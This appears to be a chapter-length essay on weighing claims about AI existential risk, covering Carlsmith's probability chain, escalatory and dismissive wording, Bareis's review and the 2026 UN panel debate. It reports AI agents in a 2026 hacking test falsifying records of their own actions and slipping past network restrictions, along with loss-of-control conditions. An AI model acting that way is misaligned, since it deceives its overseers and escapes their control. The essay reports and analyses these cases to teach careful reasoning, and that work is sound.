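Carlsmith asks readers not to give the numbers much weight. Pessimistic and optimistic versions of the premises gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022, that estimate rose to more than 10%. The 65% for the first premise dates from before ChatGPT. A reader who now considers such systems certain by 2070 can replace it with 100%, which raises the 2021 product to about 8%.

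### Does splitting an argument make it look too weak?

Critics say that splitting a claim into stages and multiplying their probabilities makes almost anything look improbable. They call this error the multiple-stage fallacy, and their usual example is Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination, which he won in 2016. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver had put Trump's chance at about 2% by dividing the path to the nomination into six stages and giving him about a 50% chance at each.

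Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the probability of each stage should assume every earlier stage has happened, but that people rarely change their minds enough when they only imagine this. If Trump had won the first four stages, he would have been a much stronger candidate than the one Silver was picturing in 2015. Similarly, someone judging whether AI systems could disempower humanity should imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions.

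People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If ten steps each have a true probability of 98%, the chance of all ten is about 82%. Someone who never goes above 80% for a single step will put it at 11% at most. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false. Carlsmith agrees with this, describes the product of the probabilities as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for other routes to the same kind of catastrophe.

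*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the premises treat safety as the default and catastrophe as the outcome that needs many steps. One could equally ask what humanity has to get right to survive. If survival needed five successes, each with a probability of 70%, the chance of survival would be 17%. Nate Soares, who prefers this framing, put the risk above 77%. Splitting a claim into steps therefore lowers the probability of whichever outcome requires all of them, so the choice of that outcome affects the estimate.

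Defenders reply that the formula itself is correct:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the final estimate is wrong, either one of the numbers used to calculate it was wrong or the chain left out another route to the outcome. Leaving the argument whole doesn't remove those mistakes. Discussing *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith adds that an undivided claim can make it hard to see how many things have to be true at once. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 report supports this concern, since it found that people tend to overestimate the probability that every event in a chain will happen. Even the Trump example is weaker than it looks. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* grants that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start, since events with a 2% probability do happen.

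Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, which again came to about 5%. This is a weak test of whether the estimate depends on how the argument is split, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the probabilities consistent across versions.

The superforecasters' answers provide a better test. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that they gave the whole argument a probability of 1%, while the product of their median answers on the individual premises was about 0.2%. The critics would predict a fivefold gap in that direction, but it doesn't prove their objection, because multiplying a group's medians doesn't generally give the median of its members' own products, and some people may have been unwilling to go below 1% for anything.

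*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that lists of alternatives have the opposite fault. If there are ten independent ways for AI to cause a disaster and each has a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one is about 10%. Someone who puts each at 5%, which hardly feels like an exaggeration, gets about 40%. When people estimate the parts of an event separately, their estimates tend to add up to too much, so a long list of "ways it could happen" deserves as much suspicion as a long chain of required steps.

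A sensible compromise is to estimate the probability of the whole claim first, then split it into steps and compare that estimate with the one calculated from the steps. If the two figures differ by a factor of five, at least one of them is wrong, and the estimator can look for the step that explains the gap.

### How much of this can software do?

Software already does some of the sorting. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards listed about 19,660 entries in early December 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model first discards news events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The system also classifies each article about an event separately and gives the event the most common label. The methodology gives no accuracy figure. Majority voting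 corrects scattered mistakes, but not those caused by wording that every article shares, such as a headline phrase that makes a forecast sound like an event.

The non-profit AI Incident Database has a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to summarise incidents and sort their harms. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* supports using the tool only if the quality is acceptable. In the best comparable measurement, Allaham and colleagues found that GPT-4o recognised articles describing an effect of AI with an F1 score of 0.82. Recognising such articles is easier than finding a mechanism or a join.

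A program that searched for causal wording, such as "because" or "leads to", would find none in "may soon escape human control". To detect exaggeration, it would also need an original finding to compare the claim with, and a forecast doesn't report one.

If a program filled in each of the seven entries correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all seven right only 48% of the time. For now, software is best suited to finding sentences for a person to check.

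### The specimen, rewritten

The last step is to write sentences that evidence could count against. METR's transcripts could refute a claim about the July agents, and medical records could refute one about the hospital algorithm. A forecast is harder, because one outcome can't show that a probability was wrong, but a date, a defined outcome and a named forecaster allow readers to keep score. The new versions are longer and duller than the original, and they leave out "and", because the evidence doesn't support a causal link between all three:

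1. In a hacking test that OpenAI ran in July 2026, some AI agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.
2. An algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients, because it predicted spending instead of illness.
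3. In 2022 Carlsmith put the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, by permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity, at more than 10%, while a group of superforecasters put it at 1% in 2023.

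## How can escalatory framing be recognised, and is it always a fault?

An editor could make those rewritten sentences far more alarming without adding any evidence. The table lists six signs of such escalation, with invented examples and what a writer would need to justify each change.

| Sign | Plain version | Escalated version | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items run from mild to catastrophic | "The committee discussed extinction, spam and biased hiring." | "First spam, then biased hiring, and next extinction." | Evidence that each leads to the next |
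| "May" becomes "will" | "Agents may learn to evade this monitor." | "Agents will learn to evade this monitor." | Tests in which agents nearly always evade it |
| The subject shifts to superintelligence | "A chatbot gave wrong tax advice." | "A chatbot gave wrong tax advice. Would you trust a superintelligence with your life?" | Reasons to expect the same fault in far more capable systems |
| A nuclear comparison states no likeness | "Nobody can recall a model once its files are public." | "Publishing this model is like handing out atomic bombs." | A named similarity, and evidence for it |
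| Precise odds have no model behind them | "I think a disaster is unlikely but possible." | "The chance of disaster is 17.3%." | A calculation, or a forecaster with a good record |
| A deadline is closing | "Companies release stronger models every few months." | "We have 18 months left to save ourselves." | A named event after which a named option disappears |

A sign of escalatory framing is only a reason to look for the missing support. Sorting a list by severity can make it easier to use, and some deadlines are real, such as the date of a vote. Giving a number isn't a fault either. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at "about 10%, and this is a guess" has told readers more than someone who calls it "possible". The decimal place in "17.3%" is misleading because it suggests a calculation that nobody did.

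### Language that plays a danger down

Writers can also make a danger feel smaller without giving a reason. These examples are invented too:

| Sign | Version with a reason or a fact | Version without one |
|---|---|---|
| "Hype" | "The study had no control group, so it can't show that the model planned the theft." | "The study is hype." |
| "Science fiction" | "The scenario needs robots that can run a power station, and nobody has built them." | "The scenario is science fiction." |
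| "Glitch" | "The agent deleted its own logs in 40 of 500 runs." | "A glitch affected some logs." |
| A motive replaces a rebuttal | "The researcher sells security software, and nobody else has reproduced the result." | "The researcher sells security software." |
| Total certainty | "I know of no way this model could cause a blackout." | "There is zero chance of a blackout." |

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave real examples of the last two in September 2026. According to IANS's *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030* (2026), Huang told CBS News there was a "zero per cent" chance of AI ending the world by 2030. He also questioned whether some of the warnings had political, commercial or attention-seeking motives. The headline of Hong's Fortune article (2026) quotes him more bluntly: *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*.

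Zero is an extreme estimate. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so no evidence can raise it from zero, and someone who meant the figure literally could never change their mind. Huang probably meant "negligible", and he did name an outcome and a date. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts the figure with his advice a few weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since a company can be careless without ending the world, but people who heard only "zero" would not know that he saw any reason for caution.

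### What Bareis and colleagues found

Bareis and colleagues found plenty of escalation in academic journals too. They searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers on AI and existential risk. The search returned 233 results, which they cut to 81 papers by removing duplicates and those that didn't meet their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

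Many of the papers treat AI as a rival to humans and measure its progress by games and benchmarks. When they discuss consciousness or self-awareness, they often switch from AI to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term they rarely define well but which usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Some describe AGI as arriving so suddenly that humanity has only a brief chance to act, which has the same effect as an approaching deadline.

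Bareis and colleagues also found that probability estimates were "very widespread", and argue that such numbers make their authors seem objective. One paper put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%. Another suggested that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05%. The second figure is reassuring, so false precision can make a danger seem smaller as well as larger.

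Their most useful finding is that almost none of the papers discuss the social and material conditions that a catastrophe would depend on, such as investment, chips, data centres, regulation and who owns the technology. An AI system can't seize computers that nobody has built, and it gets access to a power grid only if somebody connects it or fails to secure the grid. A paper that leaves out these conditions makes the outcome look more automatic than it is. One exception in the sample argues that AI progress will run into physical limits and resource shortages.

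The review ends with a checklist for judging claims about existential risk. The table condenses the checklist into eight questions and shows how a sound warning could fail each one.

| Question about a text | What it can catch | How a sound warning could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it rely on games and benchmarks? | Test scores presented as general ability | METR's measurements of task length are benchmark results too |
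| Does it equate machines with humans? | Mental words that explain nothing | "Believed" helped explain what the July agents did |
| Does it invoke consciousness, or switch from AI to AGI? | A change of subject | A forecast about future systems has to discuss future systems |
| Does it project exponential growth? | Trends extended without a reason | Researchers may have measured exponential growth |
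| Does it treat catastrophe as calculable? | Invented precision | An honest forecaster may give a rough range |
| Does it use dramatic imagery? | Alarm without content | The danger may really be dramatic |
| Does it consider ownership, resources and politics? | Missing steps in the causal chain | A short warning may have no room for them |
| Do its authors gain from attention? | Claims that need extra checking | People with an interest can be right |

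### Where the checklist goes wrong

The 1986 *Challenger* disaster, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* recounts, shows how the checklist could mislead. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Months before the launch, he warned managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that flying was too dangerous. Managers overruled them, the seals failed in the cold, and all seven crew members died.

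Boisjoly and the other engineers could name the part that would fail and the weather that would cause it to fail, which is what the managers needed to know. A reader who judged his warning by its tone would have marked it down for its dramatic language and closing deadline.

Asking who gains from a claim has a different weakness, which is that the answer doesn't settle whether the claim is true. In the dispute of September 2026, nearly everyone had some interest. Huang sells chips to AI companies, and some of the people warning of extinction worked for companies that benefit when their products seem powerful. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which is meant to be independent, had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. If an interest were enough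 to refute a claim, it would refute both "AI could end the world by 2030" and "AI could not end the world by 2030", and one of those has to be true. An interest is still a good reason to check a claim more carefully.

The checklist also detects only overstatement, not understatement. A company that dismissed the break-in at Hugging Face as "a glitch" would pass nearly every question, because the word is undramatic, gives no odds and doesn't mention AGI.

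The review behind the checklist has its own limits. Its search terms included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", so the researchers were bound to find a lot of dramatic language. They report their findings in words such as "many" and "almost no" but don't say how many of the 81 papers showed each fault. They searched on 27 September 2024 and left out preprints and company reports, where much of the experimental work on AI first appears. They therefore missed the experiments in which narrow training made models misbehave broadly, and everything written about the July break-in. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the two databases they searched don't cover all scientific views.

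They nevertheless conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible paths that policymakers must prioritise. Their evidence can't support that conclusion, because a review of how people argue can show that the arguments are poor, but a poorly argued claim may still be true, and the sample may have missed better arguments. "Wishful worries" is also a dismissive label and belongs in the table on playing dangers down.

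### The case for strong language

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price defends people who raise the alarm about unlikely disasters. The more damage something could do, he argues, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A simple version of the arithmetic supports him. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L, which otherwise has a probability of p. On average, the precaution is worth its cost when

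p > C / L

A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss is worth paying for if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%. If the loss would be $1 trillion, that threshold falls to one in a million.

Institutions already accept more errors of one kind to avoid a worse kind. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms treat many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack victims, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person.

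Price suggests commercial flying, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a rough safety standard for AI. He considers this the highest risk anyone should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. Even at that risk, the expected toll among eight billion people would be 800 deaths.

Price criticises the 2023 Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "AI doomsday". It called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. Price argues that the editors lacked the expertise to dismiss these warnings, since leading researchers had issued them, and that wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly worrying about one. He concludes that setting the danger aside requires much better evidence than looking into it does, though he doesn't argue that the warnings are correct.

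The *Challenger* disaster also supports this. NASA's managers gave a precise and reassuring figure, saying they aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of one in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100, a thousand times higher.

One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can demand attention by inventing a bigger disaster. In the formula, a writer who makes L a thousand times larger makes the required probability a thousand times smaller, without offering any evidence. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The superforecasters who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 1% were among the more sceptical forecasters, but their estimate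 was still 100,000 times his aviation standard.

His reply leaves two problems. Those estimates are themselves judgements with no tested model behind them, and C can also be large. Requiring companies to report incidents costs little, but halting AI development for ten years could cause deaths by delaying medical treatments. Price's principle is therefore a much stronger argument for testing and reporting than for the most drastic measures.

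High stakes don't justify changing "may" to "will". They are a reason to pay attention to a 1% risk, but they don't make it a 50% risk. A writer can call extinction "catastrophic" but should also tell readers honestly how likely it is.

### The UN experts' warning

On 21 September 2026, several members of the UN's panel argued for calmer language. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that they were answering a question about recent warnings, particularly from Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and claimed that the people building AI think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and co-chair of the panel, complained that people treat AI risk as either the end of everything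 or unimportant.

Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, gave the most developed argument. He distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. He said the trouble with shouting is that "someone else can also shout very loudly". Huang's "zero per cent" a few days earlier illustrates the point. An audience that hears one person confidently predict doom and another confidently rule it out can only choose between them by whom it already trusts.

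These were the views of individual members, although readers could easily take the headline to mean that the whole panel had issued a warning. The panel did issue its own severe warning that day, about the break-in at Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions for loss of control. An AI system must have a goal that conflicts with what people intended, be able to pursue that goal, and operate somewhere that lets it do so. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

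The release is mostly a good model of how to make a severe claim. It first gives the ordinary explanation, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and then explains why the agents' behaviour is a more serious concern. It also separates what happened in the incident from what could happen in the future. According to a summary of the full brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control.

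But the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This definition is much easier to meet than the one in the 2026 Safety Report. A reader who knows the stricter definition could find the release more alarming than it was meant to be.

### Replies from both sides

People who share Coxon's fears can answer that calm wording would misrepresent what they believe. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. If Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, "some experts have concerns" would describe his view less accurately than Coxon's wording does.

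They can also point to the panel's own preliminary report from July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This is a good reason to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't justify describing uncertain evidence as clear. Bengio advises only that people distinguish between the two.

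Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of escalation. They object to phrases in the panel's brief that blame software, such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is a program for storing software packages). The brief explains that words like "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also says agents "willingly" risked their reward for the group. Tucker and colleagues would rather hold companies liable for the damage, which doesn't require anyone to accept a disputed forecast of catastrophe.

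That is an advantage of liability, and Tucker and colleagues' complaint about missing companies resembles the best finding in the review by Bareis and colleagues. However, they play the incident down when they write that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". OpenAI built the agents to pass a hacking test but didn't ask them to attack another company. Careless management and misaligned agents can both be part of the explanation. Liability is also limited because some losses would be too large for one firm to cover, a point the brief makes and Tucker and colleagues quote.

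Whether strong language works is a separate question. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, recalls that in 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned central bankers that financial innovation had made a "catastrophic meltdown" more likely, though the chance was still small. His argument was careful, but people remembered the phrase and largely dismissed him, three years before the financial crisis. Milder words might have helped him, though the *Challenger* engineers argued from data for hours and still failed to stop the launch.

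### Telling support from its substitute

Crossing out the dramatic words, comparisons and deadlines can help a reader tell whether a severe claim has support or uses severity in place of it. A supported claim will still have an outcome, a way for it to happen and some evidence. The same check works on dismissals, where the words to cross out are "hype", "glitch" and "science fiction".

The other check is to replace the terrible outcome with a trivial one. In the sentence "An agent falsified records in a test, so agents will soon deceive the staff of a nuclear power station," the power station could be changed to a public library. The evidence is just as thin as before, but that is easy to see without the fear of a meltdown. The severity of an outcome should affect how much people care about it and how much they would do to prevent it, but not how likely they think it is.

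| Claim | What is left without the strong words | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly: "a catastrophe of the highest order" | Named seals that could fail and kill the crew | Severe and supported |
| UN panel: the conditions for loss of control came together in July | Three conditions that readers can compare with METR's account | Supported as a description of July, and not a forecast |
| UN panel: "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" | A trend, with no measure of how far or how fast | Stronger than its support |
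| Coxon: developers believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | A report of what other people think | Partly confirmed by Hubinger, but belief alone doesn't establish the danger |
| Huang: "zero per cent" by 2030 | An outcome and a date | Would need proof that the outcome is impossible |

The panel's sentence about safeguards is easy to fix, because the release has just called it an open question whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can plan around them. A supported version would be: "In 2026, AI agents got past network restrictions meant to contain them, and nobody knows whether today's safeguards will hold more capable ones."
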